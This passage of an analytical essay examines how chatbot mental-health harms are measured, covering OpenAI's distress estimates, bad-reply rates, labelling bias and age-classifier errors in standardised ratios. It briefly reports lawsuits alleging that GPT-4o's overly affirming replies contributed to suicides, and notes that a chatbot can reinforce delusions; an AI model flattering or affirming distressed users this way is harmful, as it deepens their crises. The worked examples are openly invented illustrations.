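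The shares of messages are lower than the shares of users because one message is enough to count a user, whose other messages may be unrelated. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the average user sends about 22 a week, so 0.01% of messages is about three a week for each user with signs of psychosis or mania. The two suicide figures are also defined differently, since the share of users includes only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts.

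### How OpenAI measures distress

OpenAI starts with written guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of each problem and how it wants the model to reply. Outside experts in mental health and safety review the definitions, and a detection system flags conversations that fit them.

Because these conversations are so rare, small errors in detection can make up much of the estimate. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else will flag 0.07% of users. If the true share is 0.10%, a system that catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest will also flag 0.07%. In its post, OpenAI gives neither error rate and doesn't explain whether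 it corrected the estimates for them.

OpenAI calls the analysis initial and warns that the figures may change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new estimates of distress. If the earlier shares still held, about 630,000 of those users would show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

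### Distressed users and bad replies

These shares describe ChatGPT's users, so they would be above zero even if ChatGPT answered every distressed person perfectly.

Some commentary treats these figures as a measure of harm. Arise News' *OpenAI Reveals 0.07% of ChatGPT Users Show Signs Of Psychosis* describes the users as "potentially experiencing distress through interactions with the AI model", and mistakenly includes suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%. Platformer acknowledges that the wider mental health crisis predates ChatGPT, but hopes that later data will show whether changes to the model lowered the "prevalence of the harms" that OpenAI tracks. A better model might not lower the prevalence of distress, and could raise it if distressed people trusted the chatbot more.

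Emotional attachment is a partial exception, because users become attached to the chatbot itself and its design can encourage this. A chatbot can also reinforce a delusion, so it may have contributed to some of the psychosis cases, but the 0.07% figure doesn't measure how many.

The better measure of the system is how often it answers distressed users badly. OpenAI gives three kinds of evidence about this. It counts a reply as bad if the reply falls short of the behaviour described in OpenAI's guides.

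| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in bad replies in real traffic since GPT-5's August 2025 version | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in bad replies compared with the older GPT-4o, according to clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Good replies in difficult tests, before and after the update | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

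None of these figures can serve as a reference rate for an SMR. The first two rows are relative changes, and a fall of 65% could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The third row gives rates, but only for conversations OpenAI chose for their difficulty. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the tests were built around cases that existing models handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Selecting the old model's failures probably exaggerates the improvement too. Bad replies in the psychosis tests fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, compared with a fall of 65% in real traffic.

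The clinicians' results have other weaknesses. The clinicians rated more than 1,800 replies, but agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Raters who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time. The comparison model, GPT-4o, is also out of date. According to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), OpenAI was retiring it by February 2026, after eight lawsuits alleged that its overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises.

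Rates from live traffic have a further problem, because they mix the two quantities:

Bad replies per message = share of messages from people in distress × share of those that get a bad reply

If twice as many distressed people used ChatGPT and the model stayed the same, the total would double. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) notes that live measurements are affected by changes in users' behaviour, and that they have wide error bars when they come from small trials before a launch.

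OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes a forecast that holds the users constant. Researchers took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. They compared the results with a similar replay of GPT-5.5. Replies that broke the mental health rules fell from about 0.03% to 0.02% of conversation turns. Since both models answered the same kind of traffic, a change in who uses ChatGPT can't explain the fall. This is a form of direct standardisation, with GPT-5.5's conversations as the common mix.

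The method has a fairly good record. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that replays predicted whether rates of bad behaviour would rise or fall with GPT-5.4 in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a set of challenging prompts. These figures cover categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

But combining the new rates with the 2025 estimates doesn't show how often distressed users get a bad reply. Dividing 0.02% of turns by the 0.01% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania gives an impossible failure rate of 200%, so the two figures must cover different things. For example, OpenAI's mental health tests also cover isolated delusions, and the replay excludes conversations that contain images or come from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

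### Comparing ChatGPT's users with the population

Platformer sets OpenAI's estimates beside a survey figure, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. This is 84 times the 0.15% of ChatGPT users with signs of suicidal planning or intent, but the two figures aren't comparable:

- The survey covers a year, so it counts someone who had such thoughts in only one week of it. OpenAI counts the people who show signs in a particular week.
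- Serious thoughts of suicide are more common than explicit planning or intent.
- A survey asks everyone, whereas ChatGPT's figure depends on what people choose to type.
- The survey figure is for young Americans, and ChatGPT has users of many ages around the world.

A rough calculation shows how much these differences could matter. Suppose that people who have suicidal thoughts during a year have them in four weeks of it, that half of them tell a chatbot at the time, and that 30% of those who do so mention a plan or intent. The yearly 12.6% then becomes:

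12.6% × 4/52 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15%

The exact match depends on the invented inputs. With two weeks instead of four, the result would be 0.07%, and with 12 weeks it would be 0.44%. We therefore can't tell from the published figures whether ChatGPT's users are more or less suicidal than other people.

The share of people in distress who tell a chatbot is especially uncertain. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that just under half of severely distressed adults who use generative AI turn to it for help. But some people tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and who later died.

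An age-adjusted comparison would need a survey that measures distress over one week, uses the same definition as the chatbot's detection system, and reports a separate rate for each age group in each country. It would also need the number of weekly users in each of those groups and an estimate of how many distressed people disclose their distress. It would need the total number of flagged users, but not their ages. The survey rates in this invented example already allow for disclosure.

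| Age | Weekly rate from survey | Share of population | Share of chatbot's users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 0.40% | 15% | 40% |
| 26–49 | 0.15% | 45% | 45% |
| 50 and over | 0.05% | 40% | 15% |

If the chatbot flags 0.15% of its users and the expected rate for people of their ages is 0.235%, the SMR is 0.15 / 0.235 = 0.64. Comparing the crude rates would miss this difference, because the overall survey rate is also about 0.15%. The age shares would need regular updates, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global and more diverse. Even a perfect version of this ratio wouldn't measure how well the chatbot treats its users, because it only compares them with other people.

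### How a chatbot can change who counts as distressed

An analyst might make "in distress" a stratum and compare harm rates among distressed users on different systems. Leaving distress out could bias the ratio, as leaving out isolation did in the earlier examples. But if the label comes from conversations, the chatbot's replies affect who gets it. Users will mention more problems to a chatbot that asks how they are sleeping and remembers the answer than to one that replies with a hotline number and changes the subject.

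The label also depends on what the company looks for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at one time searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. By May 2026, ChatGPT could connect warning signs from separate conversations by using safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier conversations (OpenAI, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). If OpenAI used this ability to label users, the number recorded as in distress could rise without any change in users' mental health.

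Parental alerts show how uneven such recognition can be. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after linking, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the testers answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced an alert. If these alerts defined the stratum, new and long-standing users who wrote the same words could be placed in different categories.

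In an invented example of how this can affect an SMR, two chatbots, one reserved and one inquisitive, each have 1,000,000 users and 80 harms.

| Users | Number on each chatbot | Harms on each chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Severe distress | 1,000 | 50 |
| Mild distress | 4,000 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 995,000 | 10 |

People in severe distress say so to either chatbot, but people in mild distress mention it only to the inquisitive one. The reference population has the same users and harms, and its labels also capture only the severe cases. Its harm rates are therefore 50 / 1,000 = 5% for users labelled as distressed and 30 / 999,000 = 0.003% for the rest.

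| | Reserved chatbot | Inquisitive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users labelled as distressed | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected harms among them | 50 | 250 |
| Expected harms among the rest | 30 | 30 |
| Expected count | 80 | 280 |
| Observed count | 80 | 80 |
| SMR | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The inquisitive chatbot is no safer, although it appears to prevent 200 harms. The calculation applies the 5% harm rate for severe cases to its 4,000 mild cases, whose true rate is 0.5%. A hospital that records more illnesses than its peers gains in the same way.

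A small change in labelling has a large effect on the SMR. If the chatbot drew out only a quarter of the mild cases, 0.1% of its users would change stratum and its SMR would fall to 0.62. The choice of reference matters just as much. With the inquisitive chatbot's labels and rates as the reference, the reserved chatbot would have only 24 expected harms and an SMR of 3.3.

The usual checks wouldn't reveal the error. The inquisitive chatbot has a lower harm rate than the reserved one among users labelled as distressed (1.4% against 5%) and among the rest (1.0 against 3.0 per 100,000). The ratios of its rates to the reserved chatbot's are 0.28 and 0.33, so the constant-ratio assumption seems to hold quite well. Direct standardisation with the reserved chatbot's mix gives a ratio of 0.30, which is almost as wrong.

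Cancer doctors call a similar effect stage migration. Better scans find small tumours that have spread, which moves some patients from the early-stage group to the late-stage group. These patients were the sickest in the first group and are the healthiest in the second, so average survival improves in both groups even if nobody lives longer.

Getting people to say more may help them. Suppose the inquisitive chatbot's questions lead some mild cases to seek care, and harms among mild cases fall from 20 to 10. Total harms fall from 80 to 70, a real improvement of 12.5%. The SMR falls to 70 / 280 = 0.25, an apparent improvement of 75%.

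### Defining distress independently of the chatbot

The most reliable solution is to fix the strata before people start using the chatbot. New users could answer a short mental health questionnaire when they sign up, or consent to a link with earlier medical records. If the questionnaire identified the same 5,000 people on each chatbot, both would have an SMR of 1.00. Some people will refuse or give false answers, and others will become distressed months later. This makes the adjustment less complete, but a chatbot can't improve its score by changing answers that users gave before using it. As with loneliness, distress that begins later should stay out of the strata.

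One outside organisation could also label conversations from every system, applying the same definitions to all companies. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, has warned that AI companies tend to publish analyses that reflect well on them, as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. A single labeller would solve the problem completely if mildly distressed people wrote the same things to both chatbots and only one company's software detected their distress.

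An outside labeller wouldn't help in the example above, where those people don't mention their distress to the reserved chatbot. The labeller would find 1,000 distressed users on one system and 5,000 on the other, and the SMR would still be 0.29. Used as strata, the vulnerability ratings in Anthropic's study of Claude would have the same weakness, even if one model rated every company's conversations. Labelling only each user's first message, before the chatbot has replied, would remove the chatbot's influence but miss most of the distress.

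Outside evaluators could instead give every model the same conversations. A labeller would need to classify each conversation only once, and every model would face the same number of distressed users. OpenAI found that rates of bad behaviour on WildChat's public conversations predicted the rates in its own traffic surprisingly well, for behaviours whose frequencies ranged over four orders of magnitude. But this method measures how models reply to a fixed text, so it can't detect whether a chatbot gradually makes people more distressed or more willing to talk.

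Simulated users can respond to the model but may not behave like real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, describes tests in which simulated users held long conversations that changed with the model's replies. In these tests, 96.7% of the previous default model's replies complied with the self-harm rules, compared with 90.1% for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies in its experiments with real users and said it would investigate the difference.

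The simplest safeguard is to publish the harm rate among all users alongside the SMR. Both chatbots in the example have 8 harms per 100,000 users, which would make a reader question the SMR of 0.29. But a chatbot that serves many distressed people well could show the same pattern, so companies should also publish the share of users they label as distressed. If one company's share is five times another's, a survey of both companies' users could show whether the two groups really differ.

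If harms are also counted from what users say in the conversation, users will report more of them to a chatbot that asks more questions, and its observed count will rise along with its expected count. The two errors could partly cancel out, but measuring how much they do would require hospital records or a follow-up survey.

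## Users' ages guessed by a classifier

Age is safer to stratify by than distress, because a chatbot can make its users more distressed, or more willing to say so, but can't change their age. However, chatbot companies often know a user's age only from a birthday typed in at sign-up, which may be false, or from a prediction based on how the person uses the service.

### How companies predict age

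OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026), the model combines the user's stated age with the age of the account, the times of day the person is usually active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the person talks about. Predictions can change, so ChatGPT may treat an account as an adult's in June and as a teenager's in July.

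ChatGPT moves users it judges to be under 18 into a separate version, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes as having stricter rules on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content. OpenAI also defaults to this version when it isn't confident about someone's age, so the version includes some adults whom the model did not judge to be under 18. An adult placed there by mistake can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, and OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age.

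Meta has more data to guess from, because it offers its chatbot inside its social apps. According to Fortune (2026), it uses posts about birthdays or school, the posts people linger on, who their friends are and when they log in, since someone who is offline during school hours is probably of school age. Its software also checks photos for visual cues such as height and bone structure. PPC Land describes two efforts. In one, Meta looks for children under 13 and deactivates their accounts, which it deletes unless the holders prove their age. In the other, it looks for teenagers who gave an adult's birthday and places them in restricted Teen Accounts.

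Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. In some US states it relies on ages supplied by Apple's and Google's app stores, as Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic also announced in December 2025 that it would flag users it suspected of being minors and deactivate their accounts. The three companies therefore respond quite differently to a user they judge to be 15.

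### Published error rates

An age classifier's sensitivity is the share of minors it flags as minors, and its false-positive rate is the share of adults it flags as minors. Correcting an SMR for the classifier's errors requires both, and companies publish very little about either. OpenAI says only that age prediction is "not perfect" on its help page, and eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* notes that Meta had released no performance figures. Meta has since agreed to regular outside audits of its age checks under a legal settlement.

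The best figure for ChatGPT comes from a leak. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's system misclassified minors as adults in about 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18. If the 12% is a share of minors, the system's sensitivity is 88% and it misses about 12 million minors. There is no matching figure for how often it misclassifies adults as minors, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode. With roughly 800 million adult users a week, a 5% false-positive rate would flag 40 million adults. At 88% sensitivity, they would make up nearly a third of all flagged users.

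*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a system for recognising minors from Chinese conversations alone, without account data. The system flagged 90% of the minors, and 94% of the speakers it flagged were minors. Half of the speakers in the test were minors, so these figures correspond to a false-positive rate of about 6%. With the same error rates, on a chatbot where 5% of users are minors, the system would flag more adults than minors. A language model generated the conversations, so results on real ones could be worse. Fifty adults also tried the task on 40 of the conversations, most of them chosen to be hard, and were right 73% of the time.

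Estimating age from voice is no more reliable. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of children under 13 to AI models and asked whether the speaker was over 13. The models wrongly answered yes between 2.5% and 42.5% of the time, depending on the model and the recording. The highest rate, for GPT-4o on six-second clips, excludes the model's many refusals to answer. It falls to 14.7% if a product treats the speaker as a child when the model refuses, and rises to 80.1% if it treats the speaker as an adult. During the study, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a successor that refused every such question, so a published error rate can quickly go out of date.

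The largest tests of age estimation use faces. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, runs software from many companies on millions of official photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, updated August 2025) includes a test that imitates a shop that accepts anyone who looks 25 or older and asks everyone else for proof of being 18. Across 33 algorithms, the share of 17-year-olds who would get through without proof ranged from 2% to 52%. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that errors and demographic gaps are shrinking in the newest algorithms. These results are relevant to the selfie check that ChatGPT uses after flagging a user, but they don't show how well OpenAI predicts age from behaviour.

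### What misclassification does to the SMR

Here is an invented example. Adults have 20 harms per 100,000 conversations and minors have 200. The classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Minors account for 5% of conversations in the reference population, so 100,000 of its conversations divide as follows.

| Predicted age | Minors' conversations | Adults' conversations | Harms | Rate per 100,000 |
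|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 4,000 | 4,750 | 8 + 0.95 = 8.95 | 102 |
| 18 or over | 1,000 | 90,250 | 2 + 18.05 = 20.05 | 22 |
| All | 5,000 | 95,000 | 29 | 29 |

The true rates differ by a factor of 10, but the rates by predicted age differ by a factor of less than 5. More than half of the flagged conversations are with adults, which lowers the flagged rate from 200 to 102. The few minors the classifier misses raise the unflagged rate from 20 to 22.

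Two hypothetical systems treat minors and adults exactly as safely as the reference does. Minors account for 1% of conversations on one and 20% on the other. The table gives figures per 100,000 conversations.

| | 1% minors | 20% minors |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 + 4,950 = 5,750 | 16,000 + 4,000 = 20,000 |
| Not flagged | 94,250 | 80,000 |
| Observed harms | 2 + 19.8 = 21.8 | 40 + 16 = 56 |
| Expected harms, flagged | 5.88 | 20.46 |
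| Expected harms, not flagged | 20.71 | 17.58 |
| Expected count | 26.59 | 38.04 |
| SMR | 0.82 | 1.47 |

Both systems should score 1.00, but the one with few minors looks 18% safer than the reference and the one with many minors looks 47% more dangerous.

The scores are wrong because the share of flagged conversations that involve minors differs between systems. It is 46% in the reference, 14% on the first system and 80% on the second. True age is a hidden trait within each stratum, as isolation was in the earlier examples.

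Adjusting for predicted age is still better than ignoring age, which would give ratios of 21.8 / 29 = 0.75 and 56 / 29 = 1.93. A perfect adjustment would move the expected count from 29 to 21.8 for one system and to 56 for the other. Predicted age moves it only a third of the way in each case. That fraction depends on the classifier and on how common minors are in the reference:

Fraction of the adjustment achieved = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × (minors' share of flagged − minors' share of unflagged)

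Here the share of the adjustment achieved is 0.75 × (0.457 − 0.011) = 0.33. A much better classifier, with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, would achieve 78% of the adjustment, but the system with 20% minors would still score 1.12.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true figures. The flagged share of a system's conversations is made up of the minors it catches and the adults it wrongly flags:

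Flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Rearranging gives:

True share of minors = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the two systems, this is (0.0575 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 1% and (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 20%. The reference's flagged share of 8.75% gives 5%.

The reference rates need the same treatment, because 102 and 22 are blends of the rates for minors and adults. The formula works for harms as well as conversations:

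Harms to minors = (harms among flagged − false-positive rate × all harms) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the reference, this is (8.95 − 0.05 × 29) / 0.75 = 10 harms to minors, which leaves 19 to adults. Dividing by 5,000 and 95,000 conversations gives the true rates of 200 per 100,000 for minors and 20 per 100,000 for adults. The expected counts become 21.8 and 56, and both SMRs become 1.00. The correction requires only the total harms and the flagged share from the system under comparison, so it keeps the main practical advantage of the indirect method.

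The false-positive rate must be measured very precisely when minors are rare. If a company tests its classifier on 10,000 adults of known age and flags 5% of them, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points. For the system with 1% minors, the estimated share could then range from 0.4% to 1.6%. If the true false-positive rate were 4% and the analyst used 5%, the formula would give a negative share of minors.

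Two assumptions matter more than precision. The classifier must have the same error rates on every system, including the reference, and its mistakes must be unrelated to harm among users of the same true age.

### When error rates differ between systems

Companies use different classifiers, so their error rates will differ unless an outside body labels all their users. Even two companies with the same classifier may set different thresholds. In Hanaoka and colleagues' tests, a face algorithm from Regula passed about 2% of minors and challenged 7% of adults when the threshold was an apparent age of 22. At a threshold of 28, it passed 0.1% of minors and challenged 19% of adults.

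The same classifier with the same threshold can also perform differently on different users. Minors include both 14-year-olds and 17-year-olds, and the younger ones are easier to recognise as minors. One of the algorithms Hanaoka and colleagues tested, from the company ROC, passed 2% of 14-year-olds and 10% of 17-year-olds. An algorithm from Yoti passed 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia but 2% of the boys. The classifier would therefore have a different sensitivity on a homework app popular in middle schools than on a companion app popular with older teenagers.

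A classifier also has less to work with when a chatbot has many new users. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested how well a language model could guess users' age brackets from chat histories with all explicit personal details removed. The model scored 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.86 for guessing users' countries. When it reached the right age bracket, it typically needed 70% of the person's messages to do so.

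Suppose the classifier identifies only 60% of minors on the system where they account for 20% of conversations, perhaps because many of them are new users. The flagged share falls to 16%, the formula gives a share of minors of 14.7%, and the corrected SMR is 1.21 instead of 1.00.

If the classifier's false-positive rate is underestimated, the correction can make the SMR less accurate. Suppose the system with 1% minors is popular with university students, whose questions about essays and exams look like schoolwork, so the classifier flags 10% of its adults. The SMR is 0.75 with no adjustment for age, 0.71 after adjusting for predicted age, and 0.65 after the correction. Each step moves the SMR further from its true value, because the formula counts the extra flagged students as minors and estimates the share of minors at 7.6% rather than 1%.

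### When errors are related to harm

OpenAI's classifier uses topics and times of day, and both are probably related to harm. A 15-year-old who asks about drugs at two in the morning may be classified as an adult, and may be at greater risk than one who asks about algebra after school. If the fifth of minors whom the classifier misses suffered half of all harms to minors in the reference, the correction would estimate the minors' rate at 120 per 100,000 instead of 200, and the system with 20% minors would score 1.29.

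A harmful conversation can also change the age label. If a girl mentions her school while describing an eating disorder, the classifier may flag her account as a minor's because of the same conversation that counts as a harm. Analysts can avoid this by using the prediction made before the study period, but those labels are based on shorter histories and are less accurate.

Classification errors affect harm most directly through the safeguards. ChatGPT treats a 16-year-old classified as a minor differently from one classified as an adult, so their risks should differ even if the two teenagers are alike. Nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that some of the guardrails worked and others didn't.

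Suppose that such safeguards halve the risk for everyone flagged, adults included, both in the reference and on the system with 20% minors. The reference now has 24.5 harms per 100,000 conversations, 6 of them to minors. The corrected estimate for minors is only 4.3, because the safeguards have removed harms from the flagged group, on which the correction is based. The system has 39.6 harms against a corrected expected count of 34.3, so it scores 1.15 although it performs at the reference level.

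Making predicted age a stratum alongside true age would remove this bias, but it would also excuse companies for failing to notice children. For example, suppose two chatbots have 20% minors and the same safeguards, but one identifies 80% of minors and the other only 40%. They have 39.6 and 47.6 harms per 100,000 conversations. Against a reference with no safeguards, and adjusting for true age alone, they score 0.71 and 0.85, so the chatbot that identifies more minors gets the better score. If the strata also included predicted age, with rates from a reference that had the same safeguards, both would score 1.00. Because predicted age is partly something the company does to its users, it should be used to help estimate true age but not as a stratum.

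If a chatbot for adults deactivated every account its classifier flagged in the reference population, 1.1% of the remaining conversations would still be with minors. Harms to those minors would raise the overall rate from 20 to 22, an SMR of 1.10 against the true rate for adults. For a product that is supposed to have no minors, 1.10 seems the fairer score, because the company failed to detect them. The count should also include harms that flagged users suffered before their accounts were closed.

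### A range instead of a single ratio

Researchers who study discrimination have faced this problem for longer. American lenders are not allowed to ask applicants their race for most loans other than mortgages, so auditors guess it from surname and address. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, used this method in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which the bank settled for $98 million.

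Auditors can use such guesses in two ways. The usual way, described in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), is to assign people to a group if their probability of belonging to it is above some threshold, leave out anyone whose group is too uncertain, and treat the assignments as true. The alternative is to count everyone partly in each group, so that a borrower with a 70% chance of being white counts as 0.7 of a white borrower. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that this weighting gives a biased answer whenever decisions depend on race after accounting for the other recorded characteristics, which is the dependence an auditor is trying to detect.

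Both approaches understate the gap in the chatbot example. Minors' true risk is 10 times that of adults, but treating predicted ages as true makes it look 4.7 times as high, and weighting each conversation by its probability of being with a minor makes it look 3.3 times as high. The bias can also run in the other direction. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) cites studies of mortgages in which guessed race tended to exaggerate the true disparity.

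Kallus, Mao and Zhou prove a more general result for cases where one dataset links outcomes to the clues, another links the clues to group membership, and none links outcomes to group membership. Except under unrealistically strong conditions, many different disparities then fit the data equally well. They argue that any single estimate is therefore spurious, and show how to calculate the narrowest range that contains every disparity that fits the data.

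The same reasoning works for the SMR. Suppose an analyst knows the share of minors in each predicted age group and the true share of minors on each system, but not which of the harmed users were minors. Anywhere from none to all of the 29 harms in the reference could have occurred in its 5,000 conversations with minors, so the rate for minors could be anywhere from 0 to 580 per 100,000. The next table shows how far different assumptions narrow the result.

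| Assumption about the reference | Minors' rate per 100,000 | SMR, 1% minors | SMR, 20% minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 580 | 0.72 to 3.76 | 0.48 to 2.29 |
| Within each predicted group, minors have 1 to 20 times the adults' risk | 86 to 242 | 0.82 to 1.09 | 0.89 to 1.47 |
| Classifier errors are unrelated to harm | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With no assumption, the ranges are too wide to be useful. This will usually happen when harms are rare, because even a small group of minors could account for all of them. The middle row is much more informative, and most people would dispute little of what it assumes. Its upper limit for the system with 20% minors is the uncorrected score, 1.47, because adjusting for predicted age amounts to assuming that minors and adults with the same label face the same risk. A regulator who saw a range of 0.89 to 1.47 would know not to penalise that system on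 this evidence alone.

Kallus and colleagues applied their method to mortgage decisions and to doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and found that better clues to race or outcomes can narrow the range. For chatbots, there is an easier way to narrow it because harms are rare. The uncertainty in the table comes entirely from not knowing the ages of the people harmed, and there are only 29 harms in every 100,000 conversations. Investigators could establish those ages case by case, from medical records, a parent's complaint or an identity check, without verifying every other user's age. If 10 of the 29 were minors, the reference rates would be 200 for minors and 20 for adults, regardless of how the classifier's mistakes were related to harm. The analyst would still need the share of minors among all users, but could estimate it by surveying a random sample.
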